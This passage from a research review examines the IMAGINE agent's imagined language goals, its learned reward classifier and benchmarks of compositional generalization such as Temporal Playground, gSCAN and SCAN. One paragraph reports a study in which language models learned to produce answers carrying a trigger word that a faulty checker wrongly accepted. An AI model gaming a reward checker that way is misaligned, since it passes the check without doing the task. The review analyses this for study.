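where TP is the number of times the classifier correctly says yes, FP is the number of false positives and FN is the number of false negatives. At 0.98, there are about 4 mistakes for every 100 correct yeses. At 0.64 there are about 112, and at 0.22 about 700. The conversion is rough, since the published figures are averages over many goals, but it shows how far apart the scores are. The flat design did so badly even on described goals that the researchers dropped it as a reward function.

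The drop from 0.98 to 0.64 probably comes mainly from the goals about growing plants and living things, which make up more than two-thirds of the test set. Unknown words don't explain it. Only 8 of the 64 test goals contain one ("flower"), and even if the classifier had scored 0 on all 8, it would have averaged only 0.73 on the other 56. Grasping is probably not the main problem either, because the version that scores pairs of objects reached 0.94 on eleven held-back grasping goals, none of which mentioned a flower.

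The large standard deviation may be part of the answer. It measures the spread between repeated runs. A run one standard deviation below the average would score 0.42, and a run one standard deviation above it would score 0.86. Since the episodes were the same each time, the differences presumably came from the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Some copies of the classifier thus learned to interpret the new sentences well and others badly, even though they learned from the same descriptions. Nearly all the copies agreed on the goals the partner had described. The partner's descriptions constrain the meaning of the sentences it uses much more than the meaning of sentences it never uses.

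Colas and colleagues suggested, but did not build, an agent that would train several reward functions and discard any imagined goal on which they disagree. Disagreement suggests that the known sentences don't settle what the new one means. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since reward functions with the same design and data can make the same mistake.

The scores also depend on how good the training episodes were. Karch and colleagues first trained the reward function on 50,000 episodes from an agent that moved at random, and it did poorly because the agent rarely achieved some goals by chance. For the final comparison, they used episodes from an agent that had already learned to reach its goals.

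Bahdanau and colleagues had more success with new sentences. They held back a tenth of their 990 instructions from training, and their agent did as well on those as on the rest. But Colas and colleagues held back whole types of sentences, including every one that combines "grow" with a plant, which leaves far fewer similar sentences to learn from.

### What a score of 0.64 means for the agent's training

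The agent trains on these judgments as if they were true, so it matters whether the errors are false yeses or missed successes. Colas and colleagues report only the combined F1 score of 0.64, which could come from a classifier that never gives a false yes but misses 53% of the real successes, or from one that catches every real success but is wrong in 53% of its yeses.

The first classifier would be much better to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) tested this by randomly flipping some of the rewards given to a simulated arm that had to reach a target, using the same basic learning algorithm as IMAGINE. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. An agent that misses some rewards can still learn from the others, whereas a false reward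 draws it back to the wrong place. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found false positives more harmful than false negatives in agents that learn from a vision-language model's judgments of whether they have followed instructions.

A learned classifier's mistakes are probably worse than random ones, because it tends to misread the same sentence in the same way every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied language models learning arithmetic with a checker that made such systematic errors. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned more slowly but did about as well in the end. When it wrongly accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models stopped improving too early, and when the word was "python", their performance collapsed to nearly zero. A collapse could happen even if the checker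 made very few such mistakes at first, because the models learned to give answers that triggered them. The initial error rate therefore did not predict the outcome, and a single F1 score is unlikely to do so for IMAGINE.

The reward model of Bahdanau and colleagues gave many false positives early in training, and they suspect that these helped by making the first rewards easier to get. But their model kept training on the agent's latest attempts at the same instructions, which could correct its errors. IMAGINE's classifier also keeps training, but only on described goals. If it wrongly accepts a scene for an imagined goal such as "grow any plant", no later training example directly corrects the error.

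The way IMAGINE reuses old episodes could make this worse. For each remembered step, it checks 40 goals with the reward function and, half the time, picks one that the function marks as reached, if there is one. This gives the policy many successes to learn from, but it also favors the function's false positives. If the agent rarely achieves a goal, most of the successes found for that goal could be false.

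In Playground, the mistakes evidently did not ruin learning. Agents that practised growing plants gradually brought them more water and less food, and their success on the test goals rose. But Playground supplies each object's exact type and size, and judging success from video is still unreliable in 2026. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on recordings of robots. The best reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5, and when the evidence was unclear the models tended to classify the attempt as a success.

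## How the agent learns to achieve goals nobody described

Once the IMAGINE agent has composed "grow green tree", it practises that goal much as it practises one its partner has described. By practising, the agent can find out whether its actions make the tree grow, which it can't learn from its partner's sentences. Colas and colleagues found that agents that practised imagined goals succeeded at about three-quarters of the held-back test goals, compared with about half for agents that didn't. Most of that gain probably came from one skill, growing plants, and the partner helped by laying out the water.

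### The training loop

Each episode goes like this:

1. The agent picks a goal. Half the time it picks a described goal and half the time an imagined one, at random within each group.
2. The partner arranges the scene to suit the goal.
3. The agent acts, and stores each step as a situation, an action and the situation that followed.
4. The partner describes the final scene. Any new description becomes a goal, and the agent composes its imagined goals again.
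5. The agent draws steps from its memory, gives each one a goal, scores it with the learned reward function and adjusts its policy.

The reward function itself retrains once every 1,200 episodes.

The learning algorithm, DDPG, trains two networks, a critic and a policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a certain action in a certain situation with a certain goal. DDPG then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated reward. The critic can learn from a step even if the agent was pursuing a different goal at the time.

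Like the reward function, the policy handles each object separately:

π(s, g) = A[ h(s₁ ⊙ β) + h(s₂ ⊙ β) + … + h(s_N ⊙ β) ]

Here β is the policy's own attention vector, h is a network that processes each object, and A turns the sum of h's outputs into a movement and a grip. The other symbols mean the same as in the reward function's formula. The policy adds up the results for all the objects, whereas the reward function tests whether any single object passes. Summing lets the policy combine information about several objects, which it must do to carry water to a cactus.

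The policy and the reward function share a language encoder, which is trained only through the reward function. If the encoder hasn't learned that a bonsai is a plant, the agent can misjudge whether it has achieved a goal involving a bonsai, and can also pursue that goal badly.

An agent with imagination picks equally from the described and imagined goals. About a quarter of the 192 described goals begin with "grow", compared with 103 of the 136 imagined ones. The agent therefore tries to grow something in about half its episodes, twice as often as an agent without imagination.

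### Rescoring old behaviour

Suppose the agent is pursuing the goal "grow red lamp". It picks up water and accidentally drops it on a cactus, which grows. The lamp is no bigger, so the episode fails.

Later, the training program draws the step in which the cactus grew and checks it against a random selection of other goals. If "grow any plant" is among them and the reward function classifies the scene as meeting that goal, the program can store the step again as a success at growing a plant. The critic then learns to assign a high value to dropping water on a cactus when the agent has that goal. This is the hindsight learning described earlier, with the learned reward function used to determine which goals the old behaviour achieved.

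The agent pursues imagined goals and also uses them to reinterpret what it did while pursuing other goals. The imagining agents did both, so the experiments can't show how much each use contributed.

### Growing plants

Colas and colleagues tested how agents would handle plants, which the partner never describes as growing. Some of the agents trained for 48,000 of the 100,000 episodes before they began to imagine goals.

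Before the agents began to imagine goals such as "grow any plant", they already carried supplies to plants when tested on growing them, a sensible guess from what they knew about animals. But when both food and water were available, they brought food as often as water. After they began to imagine such goals, they gradually brought more water and less food.

The agents learned from their own reward signal to grow plants with water instead of food, without being told what plants need. A good classifier gives a reward only when the plant gets bigger, so over many attempts the critic comes to rate carrying water above carrying food, and the policy shifts toward carrying water.

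It is less clear how much of the improvement in test scores came from choosing the right supply. For "grow red cactus", the partner adds the cactus and water, which leaves room for one random object. That object would be food in only about 3% of scenes, yet Colas and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these goals to food and water both being present.

Perhaps the test scenes were built differently. If not, the agents seldom had a chance to choose food, and much of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps just practice at carrying water to plants.

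### Success with and without imagination

For the main comparison, the researchers trained ten agents in each condition, each with a different random seed. They tested every goal in 30 episodes and averaged over the 64 held-back goals. They also compared the object-by-object policy with a flat one that takes in the whole scene at once. Karch, Lair and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Goal Imagination to Foster Creative Exploration in Deep RL*, a workshop version of the IMAGINE paper, give these success rates, with standard deviations:

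| Policy | With imagination | Without imagination | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object by object | 0.76 ± 0.10 | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| Flat | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.66 |

For the object-by-object policy, the gain was large compared with the differences between runs. Imagination made no significant difference on described goals, where the success rate was about 0.95.

The flat policy gained nothing from imagination, although it learned from the same kind of reward function. Colas and colleagues conclude that imagination helps only if the policy treats objects separately. That may be right, but the flat policy's success rate was only 0.40 even on the goals its partner had described, so it had few skills to carry over to new ones. A flat policy trained until it had mastered the described goals would have been a fairer comparison.

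### What the test goals measure

Of the 64 test goals, 44 are to grow a plant or a living thing, so the average mostly measures how well the agent generalizes from growing animals to growing plants. Eight others mention flowers. The remaining 12 are mostly about grasping, and agents without imagination already did well on them.

If every agent succeeds at all 12 of those goals and fails at all eight flower goals, average success on the 44 growing goals must be about 0.47 without imagination and 0.83 with it. The real figures will differ somewhat, but the 12 easier goals can't account for much of the gain. Under the same assumption about flowers, the maximum possible score is 0.875, so 0.76 is closer to the maximum than it looks.

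Four of the 44 goals contain the words "living thing" and don't name a plant. The agent has already learned to grow animals, so it can achieve these goals by growing one if there is one in the scene.

The partner's arrangements also make the test easier. The scene has only three objects, so an agent told to "grow red cactus" would usually succeed if it ignored the words "red" and "cactus" and watered whatever plant it found.

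Colas and colleagues worried that agents might take a similar shortcut with "grasp red tree", using only "red" or only "tree". They built confusing scenes containing, for example, a red tree, a red cat and a green tree. The success rate was 0.981 in these scenes and 0.975 in normal ones, which was not a significant difference. They report this check for described goals, so it suggests that the agents use all the words in sentences they have heard, but doesn't show whether they do the same with new sentences.

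The success rates do provide some evidence about meaning, because the designers' program checks each test attempt against their definition of the goal, not the agent's. If the agent had been practising to a wrong standard, its test score would probably not have risen. The rise suggests that for many of the growing goals, the agent's standard was close enough to the designers' for practice to help.

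In Playground, an ordinary speaker would probably agree with the designers about when a cactus has grown, but the designers' definitions would be a less reliable guide to what people mean by "tidy the desk". The average success rate also doesn't distinguish between cases where the agent misunderstands a goal and cases where it understands the goal but fails to achieve it.

### Which imagined sentences help

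To find out what makes imagined goals useful, the researchers replaced the word-substitution heuristic with four alternatives. Karch and colleagues published these figures for coverage and precision:

| Source of imagined goals | Coverage | Precision | Success on test goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-substitution heuristic | 0.87 | 0.45 | Better than no imagination |
| Oracle: the test goals and nothing else | 1 | 1 | On a par with the heuristic |
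| Half coverage: half the heuristic's goals, dropped at random | 0.44 | 0.45 | Close to the heuristic |
| Low precision: the heuristic's goals plus random strings of words | 0.87 | 0.30 | No significant gain over no imagination |
| Random strings of words only | about 0 | about 0 | No significant gain |

The random strings serve as a control, because training on extra goals of any kind might have improved the networks by keeping them from fitting the described goals too closely. Colas and colleagues also tried random lists of numbers in place of encoded sentences, and these didn't help either, so the content of the imagined goals matters.

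Oddly, the oracle and the heuristic perform about equally well, even though all of the oracle's goals are achievable and more than half of the heuristic's are not. But a further drop in precision, from 0.45 to 0.30, removes any detectable gain.

The kind of bad goal may explain this. An agent that tries to grow a lamp still practises picking up water and carrying it to an object, which is most of what it needs to do to grow a cactus. A random string of words gives it no such practice, and the policy could learn useless behaviour from whatever the classifier happens to accept for that string. Neither paper tests this explanation. With ten runs per condition, the test might also have missed a small gain by the low-precision agents.

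The half-coverage agents were the most informative because each composed only some of the goals about growing plants, which let the researchers compare goals an agent had composed with similar goals it hadn't. Success rates on the two groups did not differ significantly, and both were well above the rate without imagination. An agent that has practised "grow red cactus" but never composed "grow blue bush" apparently gets better at growing the bush too.

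This is some evidence that the agent has learned something general about plants and water. It also means the agent doesn't need to compose every sentence it will later have to fulfil. But the bush and the cactus require the same behaviour, so the result gives little evidence about new goals that require different behaviour.

### Why practice on imagined goals helps

The agent can improve at imagined goals by grading its own work. One NeurIPS referee of Colas and colleagues' paper suggested that this may work because a reward function that generalizes is easier to learn than a policy that does. The reward function can then train the policy on goals that the policy does not generalize to well on its own.

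Growing plants fits this well, because the agent can reuse its check for growth in animals but has to learn a different method.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied a similar puzzle in language models. Developers often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model on them, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model. They could instead train the language model directly on the preferences. The reward model can't add information, because it is learned entirely from the preferences. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same result under idealized conditions, including that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of functions.

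In practice, learning to check answers first and then using reinforcement learning often works better than learning to produce answers directly. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on a text summarization task and found most support for the idea that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. A simple check is easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among the policies that do well on simple checks.

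Swamy and colleagues didn't study new combinations of words, so their work supports the referee's explanation only by analogy. IMAGINE also has an advantage over the models they studied. A language model can already predict that adding a word to a summary will make it one word longer, but an IMAGINE agent can't predict what will happen when it brings food to a cactus until it tries. Practice therefore gives the agent facts about plants that the partner's descriptions left out.

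*Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* found signs that the opposite of the referee's claim holds for some combinations. For a goal such as "grasp any fly", the policy can do what it does with any other small animal, so practice adds little.

Imagined practice should help most when success looks the same as before but the agent has to achieve it in a new way. If swapping a word changes what counts as success, an agent that keeps the old test will get better at the wrong thing.

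### When the partner says little

In the main experiments the partner describes every episode in full. The researchers also tried partners who said less, with five runs for each condition. Karch and colleagues report these results on the test goals:

- When the partner had a 10% chance of describing each episode, agents with imagination did about as well as agents without imagination that heard descriptions every time.
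- When the partner described only the first 10% of episodes and then stopped, agents with imagination did significantly better than that baseline.
- When the partner gave only one true description and one goal that the agent had missed, agents with imagination again roughly matched the baseline. This was so whether the partner spoke in every episode or in half of them.

The first two agents received about the same number of described episodes, so timing made the difference. Colas and colleagues compare this to children, who need less attention as they grow up. A more mechanical explanation is that an agent whose partner speaks only at the start has all its descriptions by episode 10,000 of 100,000, so it can use a well-trained reward function for the remaining 90,000. If the descriptions are spread out, the agent spends much of its training with a reward function trained on far fewer examples.

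The experiment changed how often the partner described what had happened, but the partner also arranges the scene and presumably kept doing so. Colas and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that the agent can learn with no further social interaction once the reward function is good enough.

The partner also never said anything false. Another NeurIPS referee asked why the researchers hadn't relaxed that assumption as well. A false description would teach the reward function the wrong condition for a described goal, and the error could spread to every imagined goal that uses the same words.

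### Exploration and the watered furniture

Colas and colleagues also tested whether imagination leads agents to try more things. They counted how often an agent performed any of several listed "interesting interactions" during the last 600 episodes, whether or not that was its goal. One list came from the described goals and another from the held-back goals. The workshop version added a list that covered bringing food or water to furniture or other supplies, which never achieves anything.

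Agents with imagination did more of the held-back and extra-list interactions than agents without it, and about the same number from the described list. The oracle did the most held-back interactions, but it didn't raise the count on the extra list because it never composed goals such as "grow any lamp". Agents that practised random strings of words did fewer of the described interactions than agents without imagination, probably because the strings used up their time.

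These counts partly reflect what the partner put in the scene. An imagining agent aims about a fifth of its episodes at a held-back goal, and each time the partner supplies the objects the goal requires. An agent without imagination gets a cactus and water together only by chance. Colas and colleagues also noted in an early version of the paper that imagining agents ask to grow things more often, so supplies appear more often and the agents have more chances to grow animals too.

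The half-coverage agents did more of the held-back interactions than agents using the full heuristic, which surprised a referee. Colas and colleagues suggest that with fewer imagined goals, the half-coverage agents practised each one more and became more reliable at it.

Given the extra list, it is unclear whether watering a sofa should count as exploration. In the early version, agents brought supplies to the furniture in 35% of their attempts to grow it. Karch and colleagues defend this as reasonable behaviour for an agent that has seen animals grow and cannot know that doors don't. The first few attempts are certainly informative.

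IMAGINE never drops a goal, however often it fails. Goals about growing furniture or supplies make up 56 of the 136 imagined ones, so they take up about a fifth of all episodes once imagination begins. An agent that starts imagining after 6,000 episodes therefore makes roughly 19,000 attempts at impossible goals. By the raw count, the last attempt is just as interesting as the first.

The early version of the paper also used a count that corrects for this. It divides each interaction by the number of times the agent has already done it:

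Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢ,ₜ / cᵢ

Here δᵢ,ₜ is 1 if the agent did interaction i in episode t and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the number of times it has done i since training began. Agents with imagination scored higher on this measure for every list, so they weren't just repeating a few unusual interactions.

Playground is small enough that an agent can waste a fifth of its time and still do well, but wasted time may matter more when there are more goals. Colas and colleagues suggested that an agent should favour goals on which it is making progress, and *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in Little-Zoo, a text version of Playground. The agent is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects, and nobody checks that the objects are the ones the instruction requires. As a result, 80% of the goals are impossible, and only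 0.1% involve growing carnivores, the hardest achievable kind.

The agent learns to predict its own chance of success, C(g), at each goal g. It then compares its current estimate with an older one:

progress(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

The agent mostly picks goals in proportion to how much progress it is making on them, with some random choices mixed in. An impossible goal shows no progress, because the chance of success stays at zero, and a mastered goal shows none either. Because similar sentences get similar predictions, the agent can dismiss an impossible goal without trying it many times.

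With 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes, this agent reached at least 90% success in every category of achievable goal. Agents that picked goals uniformly at random, as IMAGINE does within each of its groups, did not reach that level in every category. Another agent learned faster, but only because the experimenters had sorted the goals for it and put all the impossible ones in one group.

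A rule that favours goals on which the agent is making progress would probably prevent much of IMAGINE's wasted effort, but it wouldn't help the agent's goals mean what people mean. In Little-Zoo, the experimenters supply the goals and the environment determines whether the agent has succeeded, but IMAGINE would have to measure progress with its own reward function. If that function wrongly accepted some scene as "grow red lamp", the agent would appear to be getting better at growing lamps, and the rule would make it practise that goal more.

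## Which new word combinations learners interpret correctly

Practice on an imagined goal helps only if the agent has interpreted the sentence describing it correctly. IMAGINE tested five kinds of new sentence, which gave some idea of when agents do this, but its small grammar had no tenses, spatial relations or adverbs. Tests with richer languages suggest that learners can usually combine a familiar colour with a familiar object. They do much worse when one word changes how another applies, as when "was" puts "grasp" in the past.

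### How the tests work

To test a learner on "red cat", an experimenter removes every sentence containing that phrase from the training data but keeps sentences about red doors and blue cats. After training, the experimenter compares the learner's score on "red cat" sentences with its score on a random sample of other sentences. If the learner does well on the random sample but badly on the "red cat" sentences, it has learned both words but can't combine them.

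The SCAN test that Andreas used works this way. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes SCAN's commands as templates with slots, such as "[action] [direction] and [action]". The designers filled the slots in every possible way, and the test withholds all the longer commands that contain "jump".

Withholding one word or phrase tests only that word or phrase. In 2020 Keysers and colleagues introduced a more general method, which divides a whole dataset so that training and test sentences use the same words about equally often but combine them as differently as possible. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes such a division of SCAN. The measure of difference is called compound divergence:

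D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

Here pₖ is combination k's share of all combinations in the training data, and qₖ is its share in the test data. D is 0 if the two sets contain the same mix of combinations and 1 if they have none in common.

Suppose half the training sentences are "grasp lamp" and half are "grow lion", while half the test sentences are "grasp lion" and half are "grow lamp". Each word is equally common in training and test, but no pair appears in both, so D is 1. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, a combination that is rare in training can still lower D considerably. If one combination made up the whole test but only 1% of the training data, D would be 0.37.

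Compound divergence measures how unfamiliar the combinations are, but unfamiliarity is only part of what makes them hard. "Grasp lion" and "grow lamp" are equally new in this example, but "grasp lion" is easier because grasping a lion is much like grasping anything else.

Grammar also doesn't determine how difficult a new combination is. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) grades tests on a scale devised by Hadley. Weak systematicity means handling new sentences in which each word fills a position it has filled before, and strong systematicity means also handling words in new positions. "Grow any plant" is an easy test by that standard because the agent has already heard "plant" as the object of "grasp".

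### New colours, places and tenses in Temporal Playground

In *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*, Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) tested the part of an agent that decides whether a sentence is true. They built Temporal Playground, an extension of Playground whose language can describe where things are and what happened earlier. They then trained a truth function that takes a whole episode and a sentence and outputs the probability that the sentence is true of the episode. IMAGINE's reward function does a similar job, but it only compares the end of an episode with the start.

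A program generated 56,837 episodes of 30 steps each. The grammar has 53 words, and the researchers used 2,672 descriptions, each true of at least 50 episodes. The grammar includes "shake" as well as "grasp" and "grow", and it can describe an object as "left of" another or as the "left most" of all. The word "was" puts an action or a position in the past, so "was grasp red chameleon" is true if the agent held the red chameleon earlier and has since let it go.

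The team compared six transformers and two simpler recurrent networks, training each with ten random seeds. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, can relate every part of its input to every other part. Two of the transformers merged all the objects in a scene into a single list of numbers and did badly throughout. The other four kept the objects separate and did much better.

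In the first test, the researchers held 15% of the sentences out of training at random. The best models averaged an F1 score of 1.0 on simple grasping sentences, 0.96 on those with either spatial relations or references to time, and 0.89 on those with both. The models did only slightly better on sentences they had trained on, so the difficulty came mostly from describing places and times, and very little from the sentences being new.

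The second test removed five combinations completely:

| Withheld combination | Related phrases still in training | Result for the best models |
|---|---|---|
| "red cat", "blue door", "green cactus" | these objects in other colours | Solved |
| "grow" with any plant | "grow" with animals, "grasp" with plants | Solved |
| "right of" | "right most", "left of" | Lower, and varied widely by seed |
| "was left of" | "left of", other relations after "was" | Lower, and varied widely by seed |
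| "was grasp" | "grasp", "was" with "grow" and "shake" | Near zero for some designs |

IMAGINE's word swaps mostly produce the kinds of combination in the first two rows. A better network solved the second kind, which is encouraging because goals about growing plants were probably the main weakness of IMAGINE's own classifier.

Copies of the same network could score very differently on the spatial and past-tense combinations, as copies of IMAGINE's classifier did on its test goals.

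The models failed more consistently on "was grasp". All three transformer designs scored close to zero when they kept the words of the sentence separate. Karch and colleagues suggest that these models learned a direct link between the word "grasp" and the feature that marks an object as held, and that adding "was" did not change this link.

If they are right, the models interpreted the sentence as almost the opposite of what it means. They would accept an episode that ended with the agent holding the chameleon and reject one in which it had let go. An agent that composed "was grasp red chameleon" as a goal and trained with this function would learn to pick up the chameleon and keep holding it, and would record a success each time.

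The same models did better on "was left of", although it also puts a familiar phrase into the past. Karch and colleagues point out that the language has eight spatial relations but only one action, "grasp", that a model can check at a single moment. "Grow" and "shake" require looking back over the episode even in the present tense. So the training data had plenty of examples of "was" changing the meaning of a relation, but none of it changing the meaning of a word like "grasp".

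Merging the words of the sentence into one list of numbers before the model processes the episode raised the "was grasp" score by 0.45 to 0.71, depending on the design, but lowered the "right of" score by 0.14 to 0.20. A designer would therefore have to know which kinds of new sentence the agent will compose before deciding whether to merge the words.

The researchers also checked whether the models were just spotting single words. They paired sentences with misleading episodes that contained either the right object or the right action but did not fulfil the sentence. Scores fell by less than five percent. For combinations such as "red cat", this is good evidence that the models needed both parts to be present. The test tells us little about "was grasp", because its score was already near zero and could hardly fall.

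Karch and colleagues conclude from the good overall scores that an agent could use these truth functions directly as rewards. I think that is too optimistic for an agent that imagines its own goals. The scores are averaged over some combinations that the models nearly always get right and one that some models nearly always get wrong, and the agent cannot tell which kind it has composed.

### Grounded SCAN

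In the original SCAN, "walk left" always translates into the same actions because commands don't refer to a scene. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) adds a scene to create grounded SCAN, or gSCAN. The agent stands on a six-by-six grid among circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. It receives a command such as "push the small red square cautiously" and has to produce the correct actions. Which square counts as small depends on the other squares in the scene, and heavy objects need two pushes to move one cell.

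The agent learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations, and an answer counts as correct only if every action in the sequence is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a standard network with and without Andreas's rule, GECA (both 2020), and for a transformer (2021).

| What is new in the test | Standard network | With GECA | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the layout | 98 | 88 | 100 |
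| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55 | 35 | 100 |
| A red square as the target | 24 | 79 | 99 |
| A target to the south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calling a size-2 circle "small" | 35 | 33 | 99 |
| Pushing a size-3 square | 93 | 86 | 100 |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 23 | 12 | 22 |

The 2020 network succeeded on one real test, pushing the size-3 square. It had already pulled size-3 squares and pushed other size-3 shapes, always with two actions per step, so everything it had learned supported the right answer.

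The network's 35% score on "small" overstates what it learned. Whenever the command also named a colour, the scene contained two circles of that colour, and the network picked the right one about half the time, so it was guessing. The training commands had referred to size-2 circles only as "the circle" or "the big circle", and the network never learned that "small" depends on a comparison.

The GECA column is directly relevant to IMAGINE, which composes goals by a similar rule. Swapping words helped a lot with red squares, because "red circle" and "yellow square" together provide what the network needs for "red square". But it lowered the score on ordinary commands from 98% to 88%. Ruis and colleagues attribute this to swaps that are wrong in gSCAN, where none of the verbs or adverbs are interchangeable. IMAGINE can swap verbs without much harm, partly because Playground has so few of them.

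The transformer in the last column comes from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). Earlier networks used the command to direct attention to parts of the scene. This one also uses the scene to interpret the command, and removing that two-way connection cut its score on red squares from 99% to 32%. Its design wasn't specific to gSCAN, and it solved every test that depends on finding the right object.

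The three tests the agent failed required a new way of acting. With "cautiously", it ended up on the right square 98% of the time but did not look both ways before each step. With "pull" and "while spinning", it reached the right square 88% of the time but left out some of the spins. With a target to the south-west, it reached the right row or column in nearly 80% of cases, but never both. It had walked south and west before, but never one after the other.

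An agent that judges its own success may have more trouble noticing a mistake about manner than one about the object. If it pulls the right box to the right place without the required spins, it has still done most of what the sentence describes, and a classifier trained mainly on outcomes could easily label the attempt a success.

### Progress since 2021

Later progress on the three hard tests came mostly from building knowledge of the task into the learner. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the first model to have any success with south-west targets, at about 12%. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) improved a simple network's results on both adverb tests by having it predict two extra sequences that reflect the command's structure. *Improved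 Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) describes how Ruis and Lake (2022) divided the agent into separately trained modules for perception, navigation, interaction and changes of manner. In each case, a person worked out in advance how commands break down into parts.

The earlier problems returned when Qiu and colleagues made the test harder by adding commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle". Their transformer scored 95% on random examples, but 59% when the target was north of the other object and 50% when it was south-west, two relations it hadn't seen in training. Without the two-way connection that had helped so much before, it scored 86% and 87% on those two tests but did worse on new combinations of colour and shape. Much as in Temporal Playground, no version did best on every test.

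*ReaSCAN* (2021) added relative clauses, which describe an object by its relations to others. Even on a random sample of test sentences, a standard network got 94% of simple commands right but only 53% of those with two relative clauses. A network that represented the objects and their relations as a graph stayed at about 97%. A good representation of the scene can therefore help a lot with long descriptions, but these results don't show whether it helps with new ones.

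Methods designed for the original SCAN now come close to solving it, and recent work has mostly used other tests. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), training on many small tasks that each require recombination takes transformers above 70% on the hardest versions of SCAN and of a similar test called COGS, and some other methods are nearly perfect. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN for a system trained only on randomly generated grammars, but that system receives a specification of SCAN's grammar during the test. Transformers trained on SCAN alone still failed on longer commands and new templates.

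An autotelic agent is closer to the second situation, because it has a partner's descriptions but nobody gives it the rules for combining their meanings.

### A robot that trained on a third of its commands

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) studied a simulated robot that has to learn both how to act and what words mean. The robot looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, a 16-by-16-pixel camera and 16 touch sensors. Each command combines one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five objects, as in "push left red pillar". The robot trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands.

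The robot learns to maximize the sum of three quantities:

r + KL(q ‖ p) + H

Here r is the reward for carrying out the command. KL(q ‖ p), the curiosity term, measures how much the robot's latest observation changed its estimate of what was going on. H measures how varied its movements are.

After 60,000 rounds of training, ten robots with curiosity succeeded at the 120 untrained commands 85.1% of the time on average. Robots without curiosity had reached only 41% by then, but got to 80.8% with twice the training, so curiosity mainly made the learning faster. In all cases, the robots mastered the trained commands before the new combinations.

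The set-up may have helped. Much like IMAGINE's social partner, a tutor's voice names any possible goal the robot achieves, even if the command was for something else. If the voice also named untrained goals that the robot achieved by accident, the robot could have heard some of the test sentences as descriptions, though never as commands.

Tinker and colleagues then repeated the experiment with fewer words, still training on a third of the commands:

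| Vocabulary | Possible commands | Trained commands | Average trained commands per verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 verbs, 6 colours, 5 objects | 180 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 verbs, 5 colours, 3 objects | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 verbs, 4 colours, 3 objects | 48 | 16 | 4 |

With the smallest vocabulary, success on untrained commands fell to 29%, while success on trained commands stayed high. The researchers conclude that a larger vocabulary makes generalization easier. Based on the last column, a more specific reason may be that the robot heard each verb in only about four commands in the small version, so it could memorize them. Ten commands per verb are harder to memorize and give better evidence of what the verb contributes. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because vocabulary size and the number of trained commands changed together.

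Qiu and colleagues found something similar in gSCAN. Their transformer needed about 40% of the original training examples to do well. When they removed a noun, a colour and an adverb, which also made the dataset much smaller, it needed more than 80% of what remained.

An agent like IMAGINE can start recombining descriptions when it has received very few. These results suggest that it would do better to wait, because its early imagined goals contain words it has encountered in only a few sentences.

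### Exceptions to the rule

In a final experiment, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. The robot had to go near the green pole to succeed at "watch magenta pillar", and watch the magenta pillar to succeed at "be near green pole". The other commands kept their normal meanings.

The robots ended with an average success rate of 51% on the two exceptions, but individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%. Nine of the ten followed a U-shaped course, doing fairly well at first, then getting worse, and finally doing better than before. Children learning English go through a similar sequence when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

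One robot's internal representations help explain the dip. Halfway through training, it represented "watch magenta pillar" much like the other "watch" commands. It had learned the general rule and was applying it where it didn't hold. By the end, it grouped the command with the "be near" commands, which matched the command's real meaning.

The robots recovered only because they kept receiving rewards for the correct, swapped behaviour. An agent that had composed "watch magenta pillar" for itself would have stayed at the middle stage and kept watching the pillar. Agents that are better at systematic generalization will more confidently misread a phrase whose meaning doesn't follow the rule.

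The exceptions may also have reduced success on ordinary untrained commands, which was 74% in this experiment and 85.1% in the first, although the experiments were not designed for that comparison.

### Doing a familiar thing several times

A new goal can also be an old one repeated, such as "collect 4 woods" after "collect wood". *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. A language model, Mistral 7B, reads the goal and picks a smaller goal that the agent can already reach, and a small network carries it out. Once the agent as a whole can reach a goal, the small network learns to reach it directly, and the language model can use it as a step towards harder goals.

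After 250,000 steps of training, the researchers tried goals the agent had never trained on. The table compares its success rates with those of three other systems:

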